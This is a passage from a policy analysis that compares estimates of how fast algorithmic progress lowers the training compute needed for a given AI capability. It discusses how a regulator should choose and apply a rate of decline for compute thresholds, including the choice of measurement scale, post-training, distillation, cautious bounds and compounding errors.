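The weak point of the estimate is the slope k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The estimate is 4x a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20x a year with the slope from Llama 3.1. Including the uncertainty within each model family widens the range to between 1x and 50x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

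They got several other answers from much the same data:

- When they estimated k from every model with a compute figure, the result was 2.7x a year. They expect this method to come out too low, because it credits compute with some of the benefit of better algorithms.
- When they followed the models with the best methods and data for their date, instead of the most capable ones, it was 9x.
- A plain regression of capability on compute and date gave 20x, but compute and algorithms improved together over the period, and a regression has trouble telling them apart.

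All of these calculations assume that a year of progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies that assumption as a weakness of the current data and recommends separate estimates at several scales.

A more direct check of the result starts with the first model in a narrow band of capability whose compute figure is known. It then adds each later model in the band that used less compute than any before it, and fits a line through these models. The slope of the line shows how quickly the compute requirement fell.

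They repeated this for ten bands and got yearly reductions from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The researchers call this method "quite unreliable", and the results support this. The two highest figures, 400x and 300x, come from neighbouring bands that overlap, so they are partly based on the same evidence. The two bands with the most capable models gave only 2x. A single pair of releases can also produce an absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the yearly reduction would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

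But the median is at least in the same region as the main estimate, and the check doesn't need a value for k.

### Catching up with earlier models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses this direct comparison as its main method. Aaron Scher wrote the analysis for MIRI, the institute behind one of the draft agreements discussed above. He tries to measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls once somebody has reached it. He distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic improvements help developers build something more capable than anything that exists. Catch-up can be faster because developers can train on the earlier model's outputs and already know that the capability is achievable.

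Scher took training-compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few that he thought were wrong, and kept only those that Epoch rated "confident" or "likely". For capability he used the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, an average of ten benchmarks. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. For every fifth point on the index, he listed the models that reached at least that score and picked out each one that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. He then fitted a line through the selected models, which gave one rate of progress for each score.

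Fifty-one models qualified at a score of 20, and eight of them set records. The line through those eight falls by 8.6x a year. The rate is about 17x at a score of 30, about 26x at 35, and roughly 30,000x at 45.

The headline range of 16x to 60x comes from two ways of combining these rates. The median is 16x, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher's average on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the scores where he trusted the data more, is 57x, a halving time of 2 months.

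The higher figure, Scher's weighted average, depends heavily on the rate at a score of 45. That score has 8 of the 68 points of weight, and without it the average is about 25x a year, while the median hardly changes. The line at 45 covers less than seven months in 2025 and starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with much less compute. Scher says that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. The median is therefore the better summary of his data.

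Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23, about an eleventh as much. At a constant pace, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of around 47 a year. But this is only one pair of models, which Scher chose partly because both were near the frontier of efficiency. The newer model also gets by with less training compute partly by using more compute to answer questions. It produced about 60 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) in answering the index's questions, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

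Several readers objected to the analysis. One argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the results, because their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models would look impressive just for avoiding the same waste. Scher reran the numbers without either model and got the same median of 16x and a weighted average of 44x. The reader accepted that their original claim was wrong but still found it worrying that dropping two models could change the average that much.

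Scher's method also tends to pick models whose compute figures are too low by mistake, because it selects the model that used the least compute at each score. An early version of the analysis gave around 200x a year, largely because the database had incorrect figures for a couple of models. He found and corrected those, but smaller errors are harder to spot. Where only a few models set records, each one can greatly change the estimate. At a score of 10, three models set records and the estimated rate was 70x a year, but it ranged from about 1.2x to 10,000,000x depending on which of them he removed.

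The dataset also leaves out many proprietary models because nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of their compute. These omissions could bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's score earlier and with less compute, as Scher thinks plausible, then the trend line for the compute needed to reach that score should start lower and fall more slowly. But missing models can also hide later improvements, and the reader who had objected to Grok 3 expected the overall estimate to be too low as a result of the omissions.

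For some older models, the index scores are estimates of unclear origin. Scher checked whether this affected the results by starting the analysis in July 2024, when the company had run most of the tests itself. The median stayed at about 17x, and the weighted average rose to about 70x.

Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and he backed it with a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 65.9 after training with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The reader who had criticized the method separately forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth of DeepSeek's compute. Although they disagreed about the reliability of the data, both expected similar savings over the coming year, well above threefold.

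### Prices and experiments

Other researchers have estimated algorithmic progress from prices instead of training-compute figures. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running benchmarks on current and older models. The price of a given level of performance fell by about 5x to 10x a year. They then looked only at open models, which anybody can host, so that growing competition would distort prices less. After dividing out the falling cost of hardware, they attributed about 3x a year to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22x, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54x to 6.75x, and pools it with the training-based estimates on the grounds that the two kinds of estimate agree.

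Three estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are similar, but they could match by chance because they come from different kinds of evidence. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year, a halving time of 8 months, is based on text prediction. The estimate based on the price of running finished models gives a halving time of 7½ months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year, a halving time of 6 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the three and criticizes their apparent agreement.

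The price estimate is also flawed as a guide for a compute threshold, because a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual to make it both good and cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting the compute for running a model tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The price of using the model would fall even though the compute that counts towards the threshold rose, and adjusting for hardware costs would not correct for this.

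Controlled experiments measure individual improvements more cleanly. The experimenter trains the same model with and without a new technique, then works out how much extra compute would have made up the difference. Josephson and his colleagues ran such experiments on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Three widely used techniques together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. But the experiments measured only pre-training loss and kept the training data fixed, so they couldn't capture the improvements that may matter most today.

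*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the same approach to a longer period. In very small models, all the techniques tested together reduced the compute needed by only about 7.9x compared with an older type of network. Larger runs gain more, and according to Epoch AI's review, the experiments imply progress of about 2.2x a year at 10^23 FLOP. Ho points out that the largest run in the study used 10^18 FLOP, so that figure extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also suggest that progress comes in jumps, which an average yearly rate hides. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

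### Why the estimates differ

The choice of models explains part of the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates 6x using the most capable models of each date and 9x using those with the best methods. Its direct check looks for the models that reached a given capability with the least compute, and gets 10x. Scher also looks for the least compute and gets 16x. Leading companies often train their most capable models with as much compute as they can afford, so these models aren't necessarily the most efficient.

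The estimates also cover different years and different kinds of training. The 2.7x estimate comes from text prediction between 2012 and 2023, while the higher ones come from benchmark scores since 2023, when developers were also improving models after pre-training. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If that is right, a few years of data that include this gain will show a faster trend than the decade before it, but they can't be used to predict whether developers will find another improvement as large.

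Most of the published figures leave out the compute used in post-training. Scher believes this is less than 10% of pre-training compute for nearly all the models in his data, with Grok 4 as an exception. Leaving out a growing share of the compute makes newer models look more efficient than they are.

Ho doubts that better algorithms in the strict sense could produce rates like 10x a year. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At 10x a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, and their designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks much of the gain came from data, because developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to material written to teach the skills they want. None of the main methods can separate better data from better algorithms, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, because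 a model that needs less text may have either.

The distinction between better data and better algorithms matters less to a regulator than to a historian of algorithms, because a developer who needs a tenth of the compute can get under the threshold just as easily either way.

Training on the outputs of a stronger model, known as distillation, is harder to classify. An early example was DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of the compute. This apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation also can't give a developer an ability that no existing model has. Scher counts distilled models, arguing that future developers will use existing models for distillation by default, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes them from its main estimate. Including them changed that estimate only from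 6x to 5x, which suggests that the choice matters less than one might expect. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the main dataset probably already included some distilled models.

Benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is. Test questions leak into the training data over time, and companies have had longer to tune recent models to popular tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish their scores with benchmarks they ignore. Models seemed slightly more capable on the published ones, by 0.12 on the common scale, or between two and three months of progress at the frontier. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The problem makes Ho more sceptical of high estimates, but only slightly, because models also get better at tasks nobody tuned them for.

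Reasoning models also make it harder to decide what counts as a saving, because at their highest level of effort they may use far more compute on each question than an older model would. Scher scored them at that level. He argues that running costs are small next to the budgets of many people who would misuse a model, and cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. One reader replied that running costs do matter for the economically useful tasks that models can currently do. Scher's approach seems right for a capability that the regulator considers dangerous whatever it costs to run, but in comparisons of general usefulness it makes the newer model look better than it is.

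Finally, there may be no single rate for all capabilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest benchmark scores that developers could normally reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier generations predicted later ones with an error below 2%. The limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If every capability needed several times less compute each year, later models should have exceeded the old limits on more of the benchmarks, at least those that still had room for improvement. An index could therefore show rapid progress because of mathematics while the compute needed for some other ability had hardly fallen.

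Ho's best guess is 10x a year for training as a whole, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he suggests these numbers are rough. He also cites a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3x a year, with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x. He supports a rate of at least several times a year by pointing to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that beats GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after training with about the same compute. He derives a rate of 2x to 5x a year from that comparison.

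The range of 3x to 60x that Barnett cites runs from Ho and colleagues' central estimate to Scher's weighted average, and excludes the uncertainty around each. The table includes that uncertainty, but its intervals aren't all of the same kind. Some come from a statistical fit, some show how much the result varied between groups of models, and some are personal judgements.

| Estimate | Method | Period | Yearly factor | Interval |
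|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Scaling law with a time term, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95% confidence) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Scaling law with a time term, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | About 3x | 1.5x–64x (90% confidence) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | Up to 2025 | 3.2x | 1.5x–6.8x (90% confidence) |
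| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Common capability scale related to compute | 2023–2025 | 6x | 1x–50x (across model families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | Least compute that matches an earlier model | 2023–2025 | 10x (median) | 2x–400x (across capability levels) |
| Scher, measured | Least compute that reaches a given index score | 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) | 2x–30,000x (across scores) |
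| Scher, overall view | Judgement from his results and earlier work | 2023–2026 | 20x | 2x–200x (80%, subjective) |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | Judgement from published estimates, including post-training | Recent years | 10x | 2x–50x (80%, subjective) |

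## Which estimate should set the rate of decline?

The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things, so averaging them would not give a regulator a usable rate. Before writing a value of g into a rule, the regulator has to decide whether to track the compute needed to match old models or the efficiency of new ones, what size of training run to use for the measurement, and which stages of development to include. The uncertainty will still be wide after that, so the regulator also has to decide how cautious to be.

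### Matching old models or building better ones

Catch-up progress suits a threshold meant to keep an existing capability in scope. Suppose a regulator set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because a model trained with that much compute had given real help with cyberattacks. The regulator needs to know the least compute a developer would need to train another such model. If that amount has fallen tenfold in a year, the threshold has to fall tenfold too, regardless of how the largest models have changed.

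Frontier progress can give a different rate from catch-up progress. If the leading company trains its next model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and gets the performance that would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with the previous year's methods, its methods have become three times as efficient. A regulator who used that figure would lower the threshold from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If catch-up progress was tenfold over the same year, a developer could match the original 10^25 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP and stay well under the new threshold.

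Catch-up can be the faster of the two, as Scher argues, but it can be slower if a new method helps only in very large training runs. The leading companies then become more efficient, while the compute needed to match an older, smaller model hardly changes.

The available data aren't enough to determine how large the difference is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the most capable models at each date with those that used the best methods, which is a rough stand-in for the distinction. With the slope from the first Llama family, the yearly rates are 5x and 8x respectively. With Llama 2, both are 4x, and with Llama 3.1 they are 20x and 30x. For the models with the best methods, the central estimate is 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. That range lies inside the 1x to 50x range for the most capable models.

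The case for using the frontier rate is strongest when a ban covers a capability that nobody has reached. Developers then have no earlier model to match, so a catch-up rate may exaggerate how quickly the compute requirement falls. But nobody can measure the compute requirement of a model that doesn't exist. Developers could also use existing models to save compute on parts of the work, so the frontier rate is better treated as a minimum in this case.

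The choice of estimate matters even to a regulator who wants to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend. They plan to keep raising the threshold because they assume that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. Faster growth in efficiency is one of two developments they say could undermine the plan. The regulator might then have to lower the threshold and add another condition, such as a development date, to avoid covering many old models. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so the assumption holds if algorithmic progress is 3x a year but has already failed if it is 10x, Ho's best guess, or 16x, Scher's median.

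### The size of run at which to measure

Ho and colleagues' equation gives the same yearly rate for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from a team based mainly at MIT, tests whether that is realistic. The team experimented on small language models, first changing one component at a time.

Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but a model with every improvement needed only 7.9 times less compute than the older design, because the improvements partly overlap. A regulator who built an index by multiplying the gains developers report for individual techniques would have overstated progress by a factor of 2.7 in this case.

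The MIT team didn't test some improvements, such as better training data and better ways of dividing text into tokens. Estimates from other studies suggest that these add less than another 10x. The total for small models is therefore under 100x, while Ho and colleagues' trend implies about 22,000x over roughly a decade. The team thinks algorithmic progress may have been only 20x for runs of 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in ten years.

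To look for the missing gains, the team trained models of different sizes with two designs. One was the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, which reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary. The other was the transformer, which can compare all the words in a passage directly. These equations describe how their loss fell with compute:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

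LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

L is the loss, C is the training compute and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage over the LSTM increases with the size of the run. Solving the two equations for equal loss shows that the advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. The team estimates a 77x advantage at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, when a notable model typically took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they extrapolate a gain of 352x from switching to early transformers.

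Another gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text. Influential advice from 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 researchers showed that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, a recipe known as Chinchilla scaling. The MIT team estimates that this rebalancing gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 compute levels. Together with the switch to transformers and a 2.6x gain from improvements that work about equally well at every size, this brings the total to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The switch to transformers and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

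This is a problem for any rule that applies one yearly factor to thresholds of different sizes. The team's formula for the rebalancing gives a saving of about 7x for a run of 10^23 FLOP and about 130x for a run of 10^26. The second figure is hypothetical, since the industry had dropped the old recipe before runs got that large. If a regulator had thresholds at both levels, dividing both by 130 would lower the smaller one nearly 20 times further than the improvement justified, while dividing both by 7 would leave the larger one nearly 20 times too high.

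The measured rate of progress depends as much on the baseline method as on the size of the run. The MIT team illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each piece of text. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because developers train each one with more compute than the last, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which implies no growth. A regulator who used LSTMs as the baseline would keep lowering the threshold even if nobody had found a better method for years. The index should compare current methods with those in use when the regulator set the threshold, in runs of about the threshold's size.

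### Does this hold for current models?

The evidence for today's largest models is indirect. The MIT team's transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360x to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x. The upper figure exceeds the 22,000x gain that the team set out to explain. The experiments also cover only methods known by 2023, and developers have already switched from LSTMs to transformers, so that change can't produce further gains. For a threshold set in 2024 or later, the relevant question is whether newer methods also work better in larger runs.

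Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews the evidence and concludes that the gains from several algorithms probably depend on scale. The MIT team assumed that mixture-of-experts models were twice as efficient at every size. Forethought cites two other studies, which found gains of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with compute.

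Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, also seems to need a certain scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before it can learn from them, and small models stop improving at a lower level of performance. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes some of the recent success of reinforcement learning to better starting models, which can earn some reward without much searching. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, and Forethought considers the question unsettled.

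Better data may have the opposite pattern. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data improved efficiency by 12x over the period, and better recipes improved it by 3.7x. The newest data and recipe together improved it by about 15x, or 1.57x a year, which is roughly half the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

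Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not apply to large models. Some design changes help only in large runs, or mainly keep large runs from breaking down. Careful data filtering, on the other hand, may matter less in a large model, which has the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. So a regulator can't take a rate from small experiments and adjust it upwards for a threshold of 10^26, because some gains would grow and others would shrink.

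Erben and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given capability to keep falling whatever the size of the model, since developers can apply more efficient techniques at every scale. They may be right, but this doesn't show that it falls at the same rate at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the decline might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but it doesn't have enough data to check.

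The regulator should rely on estimates from models trained with about as much compute as the threshold allows. Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models trained with roughly that much compute is better evidence for a threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 than any experiment at 10^19, though it has all the weaknesses of comparing finished products. Controlled experiments at the frontier would be better, but Erben and colleagues describe them as "prohibitively expensive".

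A ban makes the choice harder because it may itself change the rate of algorithmic progress. Using figures from the first version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates that the compute requirement halved about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 (3.3x a year) as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have halved about every 13 months (1.9x a year). Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would hold up better than the 3x a year cited in MIRI's draft agreement implies, and that restrictions on research would be less necessary.

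The argument is reasonable, but 10^18 FLOP is a million times below MIRI's proposed cap. Most of the progress in the 13-month figure also comes from the switch to transformers, so it is weak evidence of what developers could still discover with runs of 10^24 FLOP. Barnett's survey of past innovations is evidence against the argument, because it found that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Someone drafting a ban therefore has some reason to suspect that a rate measured in an unrestricted industry is too high, but not enough evidence to choose a lower one. A reporting rule leaves developers free to train larger models, so this reason for a lower rate would not apply.

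### Which stages of development to include

The compute that the law counts towards the threshold and the improvements that the index counts as progress can come from different stages of development. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because later stages usually use about 1% as much and because many other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they report that improvements after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so they would set the threshold according to what finished systems can do.

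The same reasoning applies to the rate. Leaving out post-training compute causes a fairly small error. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so counting only pre-training would understate the total by about a fifth. Leaving out the benefit of post-training causes a much larger error. Early reasoning models brought an estimated gain of roughly tenfold, so an index that omits it could leave the threshold ten times too high for the abilities affected.

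There is still a good case for an index based on pre-training alone. Researchers can measure loss precisely on a fixed set of text, and loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Gains from post-training are uneven and vary from task to task. Erben and colleagues note that compute is a poor predictor of performance on any single task, where the choice of technique may matter more. A pre-training index would give developers a steadier rate to plan around and be harder for them to dispute.

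But it would miss much of what has recently made models more capable. Patel and Han say that reinforcement learning produced so many of the past two years' gains that the speed of pre-training progress is no longer the most important question about AI progress overall. On the common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. All the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models. The statistical test for such a speed-up isn't very reliable, since on average it detected a speed-up in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The apparent change also began some months before reasoning models arrived, so they can't be the whole explanation.

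A regulator who includes post-training has to avoid treating a one-time gain as a yearly rate. Suppose ordinary progress is 3x a year and a new training method adds a single tenfold gain. After that year, matching an earlier model takes 30 times less compute, so a threshold of 10^26 should fall to 3.3 × 10^24. The next year it should fall by only 3x. If the rule set 30x as the yearly rate, the threshold would keep falling for a gain that had already been counted. It is better to make one larger cut in the year of the gain, provided the method improves the ability that the regulator is worried about.

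#### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning at run time adds capability without adding training compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving with far more run-time compute than they used on a task in training. The capability of a model trained with a given number of FLOP therefore depends on how much run-time compute the tester allows.

Suppose an older model trained with 10^25 FLOP solves 60% of a set of problems. A newer model trained with 10^24 FLOP also solves 60%, but only if it writes ten times as much text per problem. If the index counts only training compute, it shows a tenfold improvement. If both models are limited to the same amount of text per problem, the newer one solves fewer problems, and the index shows a smaller improvement.

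A generous allowance, like the one Scher used, suits rare and catastrophic misuse, and an equal allowance suits harms that depend on very widespread use of a model. Either way, the regulator has to keep the allowance fixed between measurements and should state it in FLOP. If it were set in money, the same sum would buy more reasoning each year as chips got cheaper, and the index would count better hardware as algorithmic progress.

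#### Distillation and reused models

The index should include savings from distillation only to the extent that they reduce the compute the law counts. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer who trains a small model on text produced by a larger one would therefore have to count the compute used to produce that text, so the saving would be smaller than the small model's own training compute suggests. Under a law that counts only the final training run, the whole saving would help the developer stay below the threshold, and the index should include all of it.

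Excluding distilled models is reasonable when estimating how efficiently developers can reach a capability for the first time. That was closer to the aim of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which was to relate a model's capability to the compute used in its own final run. But someone trying to reproduce a known dangerous capability has no reason to avoid distillation.

Erben and colleagues think another problem could also undermine compute thresholds, and no choice of g solves it. Developers might stop training new base models and instead repeatedly improve an old one with post-training that uses little compute. If the base model was below the threshold, each improved version could remain below it too. To catch these versions, the regulator would have to lower the threshold so far that it also covered a great many ordinary models. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of such a shift in 2025.

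### Central value or cautious bound

After making these choices, the regulator still has an estimate like Ho's best guess of 10x a year for training as a whole, which has an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. One yearly cut could then lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 using the best guess, 5 × 10^25 using the low end of the interval, or 2 × 10^24 using the high end.

A rule that uses the central estimate should specify the median, because different ways of averaging give very different results. Ho's interval is symmetrical around 10x on a logarithmic scale. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the median rate is 10x, but the mean is about 22x because a few very high values pull it up. Averaging the thresholds implied by each rate, instead of the rates themselves, would give a cut of only about 4.5x.

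The case for departing from the median is that mistakes in the two directions have different costs. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may escape scrutiny. If it is too low, companies face duties for harmless models, and the regulator has to supervise them. A standard result in decision theory shows how to take the difference into account:

q = H / (H + L)

H is the cost of a threshold that is ten times too high, L is the cost of one that is ten times too low, and q is the percentile of the possible rates that the regulator should use. The formula assumes that the cost grows in proportion to the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Applied to Ho's estimate, it gives these results for a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP:

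| Relative cost of errors | Percentile | Yearly rate | Threshold after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low is four times as costly | 20th | 3.5x | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Equally costly | 50th | 10x | 10^25 |
| Too high is four times as costly | 80th | 29x | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Too high is nine times as costly | 90th | 50x | 2 × 10^24 |

Nobody knows the harm from each kind of error well enough to apply the formula mechanically. But it implies that a regulator who considers missed models a few times worse than unnecessary paperwork should choose a rate well above the best guess. It also implies that anyone who accepts Ho's estimate but defends a cut of 3x or 4x must believe that covering too many models is several times worse than missing some.

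The median is a sensible choice for a reporting rule. A threshold that is too low does mostly administrative harm, and most of the harm from one that is too high can be reversed, particularly where the regulator can designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. Developers can also plan more easily around a best estimate than around a bound that may shift whenever someone revises the statistics.

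Setting the threshold too low or too high does more harm when the threshold triggers a ban. A threshold that is too low then prohibits useful research outright, and Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements generally call for a higher threshold. The reason to favour the cautious bound is that a government can raise a threshold that has proved too low, but may be unable to undo the harm from one that was too high.

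A regulator can also build in caution by setting a lower initial threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements in post-training. If the threshold starts ten times lower and then falls at the median rate, the margin stays at about tenfold as long as the median is right. A deliberately high rate widens the margin with every cut, whether or not the risk has grown. For most rules, a low start with a median rate is therefore easier to defend, though it gives less protection if the median turns out to be too slow.

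The interval has to reflect disagreement between methods as well as the statistical error within any one method. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The estimate based on the price of running open models has a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x, which excludes his best guess of 10x. A regulator who used 6.8x as a cautious bound would therefore set a rate below the median of Ho's broader estimate.

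### Does the threshold have to fall as fast as algorithms improve?

All of these choices concern the rate that would hold capability constant. If the aim is to hold risk constant, that rate is only an upper limit, as Heim and Koessler argue, because defences and institutions may improve and fewer people may be willing or able to misuse the technology. They think the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise, depending on how these factors change.

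The general rule from the start can include this with one more factor:

T(t) = T0 × (a / g)^t

Here a is the factor by which the effective training compute that society can safely tolerate changes each year. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year and this tolerance stays the same, a is 1 and the threshold falls by the full factor of 3 each year. If better defences double the tolerable effective compute each year, a is 2 and the threshold needs to fall by a factor of only 1.5. If a is 3, the threshold can stay the same.

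Erben and colleagues would also raise a threshold if evaluations consistently showed little risk in the models it covers. They ask for rigorous documentation and monitoring when evaluations show significant risk, but don't list such results as a reason to lower the threshold.

The weakness of the argument is that a can also be less than 1, in which case the threshold has to fall faster than the rate of algorithmic progress to keep the risk constant. If g is 3 and a is 0.8, it has to fall by a factor of 3.75 a year. Heim and Koessler allow for this, since they accept that AI may help attackers more than defenders and that malicious actors may become more numerous. They also write that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society adapts too slowly to more capable models.

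Algorithmic progress may itself lower *a*, because it lets more people afford to train a model with a given capability. If each additional developer adds some chance of misuse or an accident, the total risk from that capability increases, and defences would have to improve just to keep *a* at 1.

Adaptation is probably also faster for some dangers than for others. A software company can release a patch within days of learning about a vulnerability, although many users will install it late. Protection against an engineered disease may depend on vaccines, hospitals and stockpiles that take years to build. Improved cyber defences could therefore give a regulator good reason to slow the cuts for cyber risks, but not for biological risks. If a single threshold covers both, the regulator should set its rate of decline according to the danger for which adaptation is slowest.

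None of the estimates of algorithmic progress includes a value for a, which would be even harder to measure than g. It therefore seems wiser to lower the threshold at the chosen rate by default and slow down only when there is evidence that the newly covered models are safe. This default also suits a reporting rule, because developers have to evaluate models above the threshold and share the results, while the regulator learns much less about models below it. If officials lower the threshold too slowly because they assume society will adapt, they will lose access to the evaluations that could show whether they were right.

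## How do errors compound over successive cuts?

No regulator will know the rate of algorithmic progress exactly, and each cut multiplies the mistakes in earlier ones. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability really falls by a factor of g a year, but the regulator divides the threshold by h. After n years the threshold is T0 / h^n, while the threshold that would have held capability constant is T0 / g^n. The error is the ratio of the two:

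E(n) = (g / h)^n

The threshold is too high if E is above 1 and too low if E is below 1.

Suppose algorithmic progress (g) is 3x a year and the regulator cuts the threshold by only 2.5x a year (h), so that g/h is 1.2. The threshold is 20% too high after one year, about 2.5 times too high after five years and 6.2 times too high after ten. A regulator who makes smaller cuts every quarter at the same yearly rate ends each year with the same threshold, because the error depends on how much time has passed, not on the number of cuts.

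The formula also shows how long a regulator can leave a rate alone:

n = ln(k) / |ln(g / h)|

Here k is the largest error the regulator will accept. If the rate is off by 20% and the regulator accepts a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 2, the rate can stay in place for 3.8 years. Nobody knows the true g, so the regulator has to use the worst plausible value.

### A published interval after five years

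The uncertainty about algorithmic progress is much larger than 20%. Ho and colleagues put the halving time at about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. For a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP, those halving times give these results:

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Threshold after one year | Threshold after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3x | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
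| 8 months | 2.8x | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 1.8x | 5.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

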